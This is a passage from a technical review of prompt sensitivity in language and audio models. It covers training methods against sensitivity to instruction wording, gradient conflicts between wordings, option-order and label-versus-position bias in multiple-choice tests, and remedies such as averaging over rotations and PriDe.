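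Sadrieh tested a remedy on the two small models by applying the penalty at the end of the prompt. The separation there rose to 0.61, from 0.21 for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen. But the average score fell by 0.4 points for Llama and 4.4 for Qwen, and the answers were no more stable. Making the internal vectors of equivalent prompts similar was therefore not enough to make these models robust.

PPCL's penalty gave the Llama models the lowest divergence between wordings on the training tasks. But training on several wordings without a penalty had already reduced the divergence by more than two-thirds, so little remained to gain. The penalty's advantage disappeared on new tasks. For the small Llama model, training on a single wording gave the lowest divergence on new tasks but also the lowest worst score, so agreement between output distributions was a poor indicator of robustness there.

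Differences in the test tasks may partly explain why these results contrast with those in the original papers. Qiang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues tested familiar tasks, while Sadrieh and Štefánik's main test used new ones. PPCL and CoIN also mostly trailed in the thesis's test on familiar tasks, but that test used wordings the multi-wording methods had trained on. Neither of the thesis's tests covers new wordings of familiar tasks for these methods, so CoIN may still help in that situation, where Yan and colleagues reported gains.

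### When wordings pull in different directions

Sadrieh and Štefánik explain the weakness of putting all wordings in one batch by conflicts between gradients. A gradient has one number for each parameter, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training moves each parameter the opposite way. Here is an invented model with three parameters and two wordings of one task:

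| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient under wording A | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient under wording B | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average after a vote on the sign | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The gradients from the wordings agree on the first parameter and have opposite signs on the other two, so they conflict on two-thirds of the parameters. They still point in broadly similar directions, with a cosine of 12/21, or 0.57. Averaging them mostly cancels the conflicting entries and leaves a gradient about 11% shorter than the originals.

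In the two Llama models, the cosine between gradients for different wordings averaged about 0.54. The gradients for at least two wordings had opposite signs on 57% of the trained parameters in the small model and 64% in the large one. Averaging the gradients shortened them by 18 to 20%. Sign conflicts were most common in the early layers. In the large model, they were about 23 percentage points less common in the last layer than in the first, which fits the idea that early layers respond more to the exact words.

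This is weak evidence of harm, because the count includes tiny disagreements and can only rise as researchers add wordings. Different examples under one wording would also produce conflicting gradients, and without a count of those, it is hard to tell how much of the conflict comes from wording. Cancellation may even be useful, because it stops the model from learning changes that suit only one wording. The results also show little harm. On the small models, putting all wordings in one batch gave slightly higher worst scores than using one at a time, but lower best scores.

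Sadrieh nevertheless built two training methods on this idea. Prompt-TIES, adapted from a technique for merging separately trained models, computes a gradient for each wording and combines them in three steps:

1. Set the smallest 20% of the entries in each gradient to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining entries and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the entries that have this sign.

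The last row of the invented example shows the result of the sign vote without the first step. Prompt-DARE differs only in its first step, which drops a random 20% of the entries and enlarges the rest to compensate.

On the two small models, both methods roughly halved the variation in an example's score from one wording to another. The small Qwen model also became more accurate, while the small Llama model lost some accuracy. Scores with the worst wording hardly improved, which is possible because much of a model's sensitivity to wording cancels out when scores are averaged. The advantage disappeared on the two large models. Sadrieh suggests that gradients for LoRA's added matrices can't be combined entry by entry in this way.

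Part of the gain in stability could come from consistent mistakes. The measure leaves out examples that a model gets wrong under every wording, so the score improves if the model starts always failing an example it used to get right under some wordings. Sadrieh examined six unstable examples and found that after Prompt-TIES the model gave the same answer under every wording for four of them, but at least one example was now wrong every time. The accuracy figures suggest that consistent mistakes were not the main cause of the gain, at least for Qwen.

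### A mathematical account of sensitivity

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, ask why equivalent prompts produce different outputs at all. They treat the rest of the model after a given layer as a smooth function of the hidden state, the vector $h$ that the layer produces. If two wordings give the hidden states $h_0$ and $h_1$, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in the log probability of the next token $y$ by a straight line:

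$$\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0)^{\top} (h_1 - h_0).$$

The gradient here is with respect to the hidden state, not the parameters. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so within this approximation

$$\bigl|\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0)\bigr| \;\le\; \|\nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0)\| \; \|h_1 - h_0\|.$$

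If the gradient has length 0.02 and the hidden states are 50 apart, the log probability can change by at most 1, so the probability changes by a factor of at most about 2.7. A model is sure to be insensitive if either the gradient's length or the distance between the hidden states is close to zero.

Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 language models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates for multiple-choice questions. The gradient generally shrank in later layers, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew faster, from almost zero to about 70 in one Llama model, so the bound rose. They contrast this with an image classifier that moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They think language models lack this clustering and so have to learn each wording separately.

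The contrast is less clear than it looks. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. They cannot have done this for the language models, where a distance reached 70, so part of the growth may only reflect longer vectors in later layers. A Taylor expansion is also reliable only for small changes. Finally, a high bound allows a large change in the output but does not mean that one occurs, because the difference between the hidden states may point in a direction that barely affects the answer.

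Liu and Chu also tested the idea by replacing a hidden state from one prompt with the corresponding state from an equivalent prompt and letting the model continue. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average difference in log probability from the second prompt fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73 at three quarters. Some drop was inevitable, because the replacement copies part of the second prompt's computation. The test shows that the difference passes through these states, but replacing them isn't a practical remedy because it requires running both prompts.

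The account helps explain what the training penalties act on. CoIN reduces the angle between hidden states, which also brings them closer together if their lengths stay the same. PPCL reduces the difference in output, which is the left side of the inequality. If the distance between hidden states were the main cause of sensitivity, applying CoIN's penalty at the end of the prompt should have helped, but it didn't. This is evidence against using the closeness of hidden states as a training target. It doesn't refute Liu and Chu, because the penalty doesn't control the lengths of the vectors, so the distance may have shrunk less than the angle.

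### How many wordings, and how varied

Sadrieh trained the two small models on one, two and three wordings per dataset, and on larger sets averaging 5.3 and 6.3 wordings. More wordings generally gave higher average and worst scores and more stable answers, but each addition helped less than the one before. A poor wording could also cancel the benefit, and the small Llama model did better with two wordings than with three. Five or six wordings per task may therefore give such models much of the available gain, and UniverSLU's 10 to 15 wordings look sufficient in number.

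Sadrieh used earlier results to pick the best single wording for each dataset, but training on only those wordings did worse than training on every available wording. The best wording was also the same for both models on only about 30% of the datasets. The writer of a training set can't easily tell which wordings a model will learn from most, which is a good reason to include several.

The number of wordings is also a poor measure of their variety. UniverSLU's training wordings for emotion all shared a keyword, so the model had little practice recognising the task without it. Five wordings with different vocabulary and sentence structure might teach more, but Sadrieh's experiment doesn't test this, because it changes the number of wordings without controlling how similar they are. Wordings for robots would need to vary the names of objects, since replacing those caused the largest losses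 in *LIBERO-Para*.

Training on several wordings of one task teaches a model which differences in an instruction it can ignore, because the correct answer stays the same. The model learns which differences matter from different tasks on the same input, since their correct answers differ. *Self-Instruct* and *FineInstructions* mainly add tasks, and a model could train on thousands of them but see only one wording of each.

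A model trained on many tasks with only one wording for each can come to depend on the exact phrase. If a model is trained on many wordings but can recognise each task from the input, it does not need the instruction. Training data can guard against both problems by pairing the same recording with several tasks and wording each task in several ways, for example by asking about the speaker's mood in five ways and the speaker's gender in five others.

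## What changes when options are reordered

Rewording an instruction leaves the correct reply unchanged, but reordering an option list usually changes it, because the right option gets a new label.

### Order invariance

Take a question $q$ with $K$ options, and let $z(q,\pi)$ be the option the model chooses when the list is in order $\pi$. An option here means its text, whatever its label. The model is order-invariant on this question if

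$$z(q,\pi) = z(q,\pi') \quad \text{for every two orders } \pi \text{ and } \pi'.$$

Four options can be arranged in $4! = 24$ orders. A model that answers "A" in all 24 isn't order-invariant, because the text labeled "A" depends on the order.

Some definitions of order invariance are stricter than requiring the same answer in every order, and others are looser. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) requires each option to keep the same probability in every order. A model could fail this test and still give the same answer each time, for example if the right option has a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.6 in another. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires only that accuracy stay about the same, which a model can achieve while changing many of its answers.

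### Content, label and position

Each entry in an option list has a text, a label and a position. In the usual test, researchers reorder the texts but keep the labels A to D in order, so every text that moves changes both its label and its position. If the model picks "A" too often, this test can't show whether it favours the letter or the first position.

A school science question used by Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asks which type of energy a radiator gives off. The table shows how three extreme models would answer it:

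| List as printed | Goes by content | Always answers "A" | Always takes the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. heat, B. light, C. solar, D. electrical | heat | heat | heat |
| A. electrical, B. heat, C. light, D. solar | heat | electrical | electrical |
| D. electrical, C. heat, B. light, A. solar | heat | solar | electrical |
| B. heat, A. electrical, C. light, D. solar | heat | electrical | heat |

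All three models answer correctly in the original order. The second list is an ordinary shuffle, which exposes both faulty models but doesn't distinguish them. The third list keeps the texts in the same places but gives them new labels, and the fourth moves "heat" to the top along with its label. Either of these last two lists shows whether a model favours a letter or a position.

Real models are less extreme. Ok and colleagues gave this question to Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, in all four rotations of the list (a rotation moves every option down one place and the last one to the top). It answered "A" each time, so it was right once and wrong three times. In the three wrong cases, nearly all the probability was split between the right answer, "heat", which had between 32 and 44%, and the option at "A".

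A model's overall preference for a letter and its tendency to change answers are different things. Ok and colleagues prove how they are related when every option appears equally often in every position. A stable answer then falls on each letter equally often, so only changing answers can make the letter counts uneven. Let $FL$ be the share of questions whose answer changes, $f$ the shares of all answers that fall on each letter, and $g$ the same shares among the changing questions only. With standard deviations taken across the letters,

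$$\mathrm{std}(f) = FL \cdot \mathrm{std}(g).$$

Counting how often a model chooses each letter doesn't show how often it changes its answer when the options are reordered. Suppose two models both choose "A" 31% of the time and each other letter 23%. The first could be changing its answer on 40% of questions, with 40% of those answers on "A", while the second changes it on only 10%, with 85% of those answers on "A". A model could even favour "A" on some questions and "D" on others, choose all letters equally often overall, and still change every answer.

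### When a new order makes a new question

Shuffling some lists of options changes their meaning. If one option reads "both B and D", it refers to different options after a shuffle, and perhaps to itself. "All of the above" stops making sense at the top of a list. A model may be right to change its answer to such a question, so researchers need to rewrite or remove these options before testing for order invariance.

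Ordered scales are a less obvious case. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) includes a test in which models rate texts from 1 for "very negative" to 5 for "very positive", and then with the numbers reversed. The reversed task is clear, but it conflicts with the common convention that a high number is good. Giving a glowing review a 5 on the reversed scale is a mistake that many people would also make.

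Randomly shuffling the options breaks up the order of a scale. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) compared two random orders of the options for questions with scales and questions with unordered categories. The models chose the same option in both orders for only 58.1 to 78.0% of the scale questions, compared with at least 95.6% of the category questions. Average accuracy changed by less than one point. A preference for certain positions may not explain all of the gap in consistency, because neighbouring grades on a scale are easy to confuse and a jumbled scale is harder to read.

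Numerical options raise the same problem. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) found that shuffling had the largest effects in problem-solving subjects such as high-school mathematics. People who design exams recommend listing numbers in ascending or descending order, and the paper reports that more than 95% of the original MMLU is in logical order, presumably counting only questions whose options have such an order. Shuffling removes this order, which helps weaker students and may help models. Comparing ascending with descending order would be a fairer test.

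Finally, a question may have two defensible answers. In an example from *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023), the model must say what most items in shops are "even when they are on sale", and the options include both "overpriced" and "expensive". *Maya a1* (2026) points out that any model's answers to such questions will flip, so a measured flip rate is an upper limit on the effect of position.

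### Labels or positions

Researchers disagree about whether models favour certain labels or certain positions. The best-known argument that they favour labels comes from Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), who tested 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They first measured how much scores changed when they moved every correct answer to the same letter. Llama-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU in the original order, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. GPT-3.5 did best with the correct answers at C (74.2%) and worst with them at D (60.9%).

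They then tried to separate label from position. For each letter, they calculated the share of questions the model got right when that letter was correct, and took the standard deviation of these shares. The result is zero if the model does equally well on every letter. For GPT-3.5 it was as follows:

| Option list | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Labels in random order, such as B, D, A, C | 5.1 | 3.7 |
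| No labels | 1.0 | 0.6 |

When the labels are in random order, each letter appears in every position, so a preference for position alone averages out. The imbalance hardly changed, so position can't have been its main source. It almost disappeared when the letters were removed. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the imbalance arises mainly because models give some letters more probability from the start, regardless of the options' content.

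This is good evidence about GPT-3.5 but weaker evidence about models in general. Removing the labels also changed how the models answered. GPT-3.5 had to write out the text of its chosen option, and Zheng and colleagues scored the open models by the probability of each option's text. Several models, including Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, still clearly favoured some positions without labels. For two Llama 2 models, the imbalance grew slightly on both benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues accept that position also matters but describe its effect as irregular.

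Another test keeps each label attached to its text. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, always made D the correct option and put it last, and listed the others as A, B, C or as B, A, C. The table shows which wrong options two models chose in simple mathematics questions:

| Share of wrong answers (%) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
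| GPT-3.5, listed A, B, C | 22 | 60 | 18 |
| GPT-3.5, listed B, A, C | 3 | 61 | 36 |
| ChatGLM-6B, listed A, B, C | 17 | 69 | 14 |
| ChatGLM-6B, listed B, A, C | 57 | 22 | 11 |

GPT-3.5 seemed to favour the label "B", which it chose equally often in first and second place. ChatGLM seemed to favour the second position, mostly choosing that option whether it was labelled A or B. These results come from the errors on only 300 questions, and the last row adds up to 90%, so it must contain a mistake. Even so, the two models appear to differ. On Chinese questions about maternity and infant care, GPT-3.5 followed neither pattern. When it answered wrongly, it chose the first option 41% of the time if that option was labelled A and 83% if it was labelled B, so label and position can also act together.

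Newer studies find a larger role for position. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) had three models choose among the answers to legal questions without seeing the questions. It tested whether their preferences moved when the labels changed, and found that the bias depended more on position than on labels. But models that can't see the question have little except the list of answers to go on, so position may matter less in ordinary use. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) looked at models that write multiple-choice questions. Without labels, they put the correct answer first more often. This is a clear effect of position alone, though in a different task.

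The disagreement probably exists because the answer varies between models. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tested models on nonsense questions and found that they relied to varying degrees on position, on the label, and on which answers were correct in the worked examples. The distinction between position and label makes no practical difference if lists always run from A to D, but it matters more when a model trained with one set of labels has to answer with another.

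### Early measurements

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka were among the first to measure how much reordering the options could change a model's score. They gave GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, questions from five sets and used the correct answers to find the best and worst order for each question. The gap between the best-order and worst-order scores ranged from 13.1 points for GPT-4 to 74.1 points for InstructGPT, both on logic puzzles.

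Each of these gaps is better understood as the share of questions that the model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. It runs from the worst case to the best, and a different order may be worst for each question. Later papers sometimes treat the gaps as losses, and *GYROval* (2026) describes them as performance decrements of 13 to 75%. Measured from the original order, GPT-4's score on the logic puzzles fell from 92.3% to 84.2% in the worst case, a loss of 8.1 points. Even causing that loss would take an opponent who knows the answers and can pick the worst order for each question.

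Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested that order matters when a model is undecided between its top two or three options. They found that more than 60% of the questions on which GPT-4 was sensitive to order were also sensitive for InstructGPT. Ok and colleagues later found stronger evidence for this idea in 41 open models by measuring the gap in probability between a model's two leading options in the original order. When a question whose answer changes with reordering is compared with one whose answer doesn't, the question that changes has the smaller gap about 85% of the time. The figure is still 76% among questions the model always gets wrong, so a small gap isn't just a sign of low accuracy.

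Gupta and colleagues shuffled the answer options throughout MMLU twice and counted how often ten open models were right both in the original order and after a shuffle. By this measure, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B fell from its original score of 80.3% to 75.3%, and Falcon-40B fell from 54.7% to 39.8%. A score that requires two right answers can't exceed the original one, so these falls don't mean that accuracy on the shuffled test was lower. Falcon-40B lost 27% of its originally correct answers after a shuffle, but it may have gained others.

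### Forcing the right answer into each position

By late 2026, researchers had repeated such tests on much larger models. In their October study of position bias, Li and colleagues ran each of eight models on MMLU four times, placing the correct option first in every question, then second, then third, then fourth. The labels stayed in alphabetical order, so the correct option's label changed with its position. The models answered either directly or after reasoning, with or without five worked examples. None used its built-in reasoning mode in this comparison.

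The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in points:

| Model | Direct | Direct, five examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
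| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

With five worked examples in the prompt, the smallest model's score fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from first to second place. The examples, which came from a follow-up to the FLAN collection, also increased the gap for Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct letters may be unevenly distributed in such examples. If so, the prompt led the models to favour a letter.

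Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less affected, but that conclusion depends heavily on the smallest model. Averaged over the four settings, the gap was 20.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.4 for Qwen3-8B, 6.6 for Qwen3-235B and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. Above 8 billion parameters, size is a poor predictor of the gap.

Reasoning before answering had a more consistent effect. Without worked examples, the instruction "Let's think step by step" reduced the gap for six of the eight models, including a drop from 12.1 to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B. GPT-5.2's gap stayed the same and DeepSeek-V3.2's grew slightly. DeepSeek-V3.2 was steadier still with its built-in reasoning mode turned on, while DeepSeek-V4 had little room to improve. Zheng and colleagues had found almost no benefit from reasoning in GPT-3.5, so reasoning may only help models that do it well enough to reach an answer before they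 choose its label.

For some models, the gap between the best and worst of four scores was far larger in other languages than in English, even when they reasoned first. Qwen3-32B's gap was 2.9 points in English and 2.6 in Chinese, but 29.5 in Arabic. Qwen3-30B's was 3.4 in English and 27.5 in Japanese, and GPT-5.2's was 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4's stayed at or below 3.4 points in all five languages. The tests in other languages used only 1,425 questions each. At 80% accuracy, the best and worst scores could easily differ by about two points through chance, so the smallest gaps mean little, but gaps above 20 points are real. These large gaps follow no obvious pattern across languages, and the study doesn't explain them.

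Small models also change many answers when the prompt has no worked examples to mislead them. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) gave two Qwen3 models 1,200 questions, each with its options in eight different orders. The 0.6-billion-parameter model changed its answer at least once on 77% of the questions, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 55%. Khan and colleagues also simulated compressing the models to save memory, by storing the parameters in 4 bits instead of 16. The rate at which the smaller model's answer changed between two orders then rose from 42% to 64%. Its accuracy also fell by 14 percentage points, which is enough to account for the extra changes.

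### Why strong models are hard to test

A model that is nearly always right has few answers that reordering could change. The limit on changed answers between two prompts extends to $K$ rotations of a list. If $A$ is the model's average accuracy over them, then

$$FL \le K(1-A).$$

With four options, at most 20% of the answers can change at 95% accuracy, and at most 4% at 99% accuracy. A small effect of order may therefore be due more to easy questions than to the model.

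Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 questions from five MMLU subjects with the answer options in every possible order, using 24,000 requests. Position bias was statistically detectable only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Tamba concludes that when a stronger model shows no bias on MMLU, the result should count as "not measurable, not unbiased".

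The upper limit depends on the size of the test. If 24,000 requests are spread evenly, they allow 50 questions per model and subject. A model with 97% accuracy would give only 36 wrong answers across all 24 orders, too few to establish a pattern. Harder questions would help more than additional ones would. The lower limit seems less general, since Khan and colleagues found clear effects of order in a model with 49% accuracy.

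Strong models also need a comparison with repeated prompts. Ok and colleagues put 535 MMLU questions to three OpenAI models, once in each rotation and a second time in the original order:

| Answers that differ between two calls (%) | Same order | Different orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8 | 21.0 |

Reordering clearly changed more answers than repetition did only for GPT-6 Luna.

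The choice of statistical test also affects which changes a study can detect. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares reasoning models on questions from the US law school admission test, in the original order and in one shuffled order. It uses McNemar's test, which checks whether more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model that gets everything right in the original order must make at least six errors in the shuffled version for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, so near-perfect models will often pass even if option order affects their answers. The study also uses an equivalence test, which is more demanding because it requires evidence that the two accuracies are within two points of each other. Both tests compare accuracy, so neither detects a switch from one wrong option to another. A separate test checks whether a model chooses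 every letter equally often, which can reveal an overall preference for a letter but not every changed answer.

### How much two orders can show

López and colleagues tried all 24 orders on their four audio models. The table gives results for two of their three benchmarks. The first covers speech, music and other sounds, and the second covers speech only. "Agreement" is how often two orders led to the same answer:

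| Model | Mixed sounds: accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | Right in all 24 (%) | Speech: accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | Right in all 24 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 57.3–63.0 | 80 | 43 | 38.2–42.8 | 63 | 15 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 71.4–74.0 | 88 | 63 | 60.2–61.4 | 76 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 65.3–70.6 | 76 | 49 | 62.0–63.4 | 63 | 40 |
| Kimi-Audio | 58.9–71.1 | 69 | 33 | 57.5–59.8 | 64 | 27 |

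Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on the speech questions varied by only 1.4 points across option orders, but its answers differed between two orders on an average of 37% of questions. Over all three benchmarks, answers differed between two orders on 12 to 37% of questions, and between two wordings of the question on 10 to 21%. These audio models were usually more sensitive to option order than to question wording.

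Kimi-Audio also scored highest on the mixed benchmark with the original order, reaching 71.1% compared with an average of 63.8% across the 24 orders. This could be luck, or the model may have seen the questions in that order during training. *Does Question Really Matter?* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that biased answers in language models were strongly linked to test questions in the training data, and that option position had a relatively minor effect. López and colleagues' results don't show whether Kimi-Audio saw the test questions in training.

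Testing fewer orders misses some unstable questions. When Ok and colleagues tested eight open models with the options in all 24 orders, an average of 47.2% of answers changed at least once. With only the four rotations, the figure was 37.7%. Of the answers that were stable under the rotations, about one in ten changed under another set of four orders.

Two orders miss many more. Suppose a model gives one answer to a question in $k$ of the 24 orders and another answer in the rest. Two different orders picked at random disagree with probability

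$$\frac{2k(24-k)}{24 \times 23}.$$

Four options can be arranged in 24 orders. If a model gives one answer in 23 of them and a different answer in the other, two orders drawn at random have an 8% chance of producing different answers. The chance is 29% if four orders produce the different answer, and 52% if the orders are evenly split between two answers. Testing a pair of orders can give a fair estimate of how often a single reordering changes an answer, especially if researchers draw a new pair for each question. But it can't show that a particular answer would stay the same in every order.

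Arora and colleagues tested UniverSLU on two option orders and reported only the average accuracy. The four emotions can be listed in 24 orders. The average could also hide a preference for the first option, because UniverSLU's emotion test uses the same list for every clip, whereas each MMLU question has its own options. A model with this preference would answer "happy" more often when "happy" came first. It would get more happy clips right and more of the others wrong, so its total accuracy might hardly change. Accuracy for each emotion under each order would reveal the preference.

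UniverSLU may still be less sensitive to option order than the audio models above, because its training included shuffled lists. Testing the four rotations would be a quick way to check, since they put each emotion in each position once. Longer lists have too many orders to test them all. Twelve options have 479,001,600, and *Maya a1* samples six of them, which is too few to put every option in every position, whereas twelve rotations would be enough.

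## Making answers independent of option order

A program can make a model's answers independent of option order because it can list every order in advance. A list of $k$ options has $k!$ orders, which normally all mean the same thing unless an option refers to others by letter, as in "both B and D". This method doesn't work for wording, because nobody can list every way to ask about a speaker's mood, and someone has to judge whether each new phrasing still asks for the same thing. Training on several wordings can make a model's answers more consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that they will stay consistent under a new wording.

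The exact remedy that needs the least computation is to sort the options alphabetically before the model reads them. The same options then produce the same prompt, and so the same answer, whatever order the user lists them in. But sorting doesn't remove the model's bias towards certain positions. If a speech model favours the first option, "angry" will always have an advantage over "happy", "neutral" and "sad" because it comes first alphabetically. The other remedies try to remove this advantage as well as stop answers from changing when the options are reordered.

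### Averaging over orders

To do both, a program can put the question to the model in every order and average the probability that each option $o$ receives:

$$\bar{P}(o) = \frac{1}{k!} \sum_{\sigma} P(o \mid \sigma).$$

The sum runs over all orders $\sigma$, so the user's own order can't affect the result, whatever biases the model has. This requires that the model always give the same output for the same prompt and that the program break ties by the options' text, not by their place in the list.

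Most researchers average over the $k$ rotations instead, because $k!$ grows so quickly. With three options there are six orders, which form two sets of rotations:

| Rotations of "happy, sad, angry" | Rotations of "happy, angry, sad" |
|---|---|
| happy, sad, angry | happy, angry, sad |
| sad, angry, happy | angry, sad, happy |
| angry, happy, sad | sad, happy, angry |

Each column puts every emotion in every position once, so averaging over a column cancels a fixed preference for a position or label. But the two columns have no order in common, so averaging over rotations guarantees two users the same answer only if one user's list is a rotation of the other's. Suppose a model rates "sad" and "angry" equally, except that it favours whichever comes right after "happy". In the left column that is "sad" twice and "angry" never, and in the right column it is the reverse. Averaging over rotations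 would then give "sad" to one user and "angry" to another. Averaging over all six orders cancels this effect, because "sad" and "angry" each follow "happy" twice.

The table shows the cost for three lengths of list. Lists of 12 and 69 options both occur in UniverSLU's datasets.

| Options | Prompts for every order | Prompts for the rotations | Options read over all rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 16 |
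| 12 | 479,001,600 | 12 | 144 |
| 69 | about $1.7 \times 10^{98}$ | 69 | 4,761 |

The prompts for different option orders are identical up to the option list, so a program can run the model on the shared part once and reuse the stored result. In UniverSLU, the encoder's only input is the recording, so only the decoder would have to run again for each order.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, show when rotating the options exactly removes a model's preference for certain positions. Suppose the model's score for option $i$ at position $j$, before conversion to a probability, is $c_i + b_j$, where $c_i$ depends on the option's content and $b_j$ on its position. Over the $k$ rotations, each option appears once in every position, so the options' total scores differ only through $c_i$. Averaging log-probabilities therefore recovers the content scores exactly, while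 averaging probabilities generally doesn't. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses this cancellation to read choices from small models that strongly favour certain positions.

Real models don't fit this formula perfectly. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models on two tasks with 20 options each. With a single prompt, reversing the list changed 33% of answers on both tasks. Averaging over rotations would have eliminated these changes if the formula held, but reversal still changed 14% of answers on one task and 18% on the other. On a task with two options, where the rotations cover every possible order, averaging reduced the rate from 18% to zero.

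Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, found even more instability on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Shuffling the options changed 44.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers with one prompt and 24.7% after averaging over rotations. Sorting the options before rotating them would remove these changes, since every initial order would produce the same set of prompts. Zhang and colleagues proposed this but didn't test it.

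One way to use fewer rotations of the option order is to stop once the leading option is far enough ahead. In tests with one model, this method needed an average of 10.6 of 18 rotations on one task and 9.0 of 20 on another. A check on separate inputs showed, with 95% confidence, that at least 99.2% of answers matched those from the full set of rotations. With a second model, the method couldn't guarantee even 99% agreement on either task.

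### Estimating a preference and dividing it out

PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues developed, uses rotations for only a small sample of questions. It assumes that the probability of a label $d_i$ is proportional to the model's preference for that label times its belief in the option printed there:

$$P(d_i \mid \sigma) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d_i) \times P_{\text{belief}}(o_{\sigma(i)}),$$

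where $o_{\sigma(i)}$ is the option next to label $d_i$ in order $\sigma$. Here is an invented model that favours "A" over "B" and "C" by 2 to 1. It believes in "happy", "sad" and "angry" in the ratio 2 to 3 to 1.

| List as printed | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. happy, B. sad, C. angry | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| A. sad, B. angry, C. happy | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
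| A. angry, B. happy, C. sad | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.429 |

In the first order the model answers "happy", although it believes more strongly in "sad". PriDe corrects this in four steps:

1. Pick a small random sample of the questions, such as 5%, and run every rotation of each one.
2. For each sampled question, take the geometric mean of each label's column and rescale the results to add up to 1. In the table, this gives 0.50 for A and 0.25 each for B and C. Every option appears once in each column, so the beliefs affect all columns equally and only the preference for labels remains.
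3. Average these estimates over the sampled questions.
4. Ask each remaining question once and divide the probabilities by the estimate.

Suppose the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 on a new question. Dividing by 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 gives 0.90, 1.40 and 0.80, which rescale to 0.29, 0.45 and 0.26, so the answer changes from A to B. The sampled questions don't need this step, because the program can average their rotations directly. Averaging the table by emotion instead of by label gives "happy" 0.33, "sad" 0.50 and "angry" 0.17, which are the model's underlying probabilities for the emotions.

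PriDe doesn't require any correct answers. With a 5% sample, it averages 1.15 prompts per question for four options, 1.55 for 12 and 4.4 for 69. But it does need the model's probabilities for the options. GPT-3.5 didn't provide them, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled answers. When an interface returns only text and repeated sampling is too expensive, reordering the options and taking a vote is the practical choice.

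The method's main weakness is that it applies a single preference to every question. If a model favours "A" on one question and "C" on another, dividing by the average corrects neither properly. Ok and colleagues found that PriDe evened out how often each letter was chosen but left the share of questions whose answers changed almost the same.

The comparison method prompts the model twice per question, once with the options in their given order and once in reverse. It multiplies each option's two probabilities and picks the option with the largest product. This reduced the number of questions whose answers changed by about a third. Reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so a steady preference for earlier letters cancels out, but a preference for A and D over B and C remains.

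Another measure is how much accuracy varies with the letter assigned to the correct answer. PriDe reduced the gap between the best and worst letters from 16.7 points to 9.6, and the reversal method reduced it to 8.2, so the two helped about equally. Using both reduced it to 5.3.

### Shuffling options during training

Training on shuffled option lists, as UniverSLU did with three random orders, requires no extra computation at inference. The correct option appears in different positions during training, so relying on position doesn't help the model predict it. But shuffling doesn't guarantee the same answer in every order, particularly on difficult questions.

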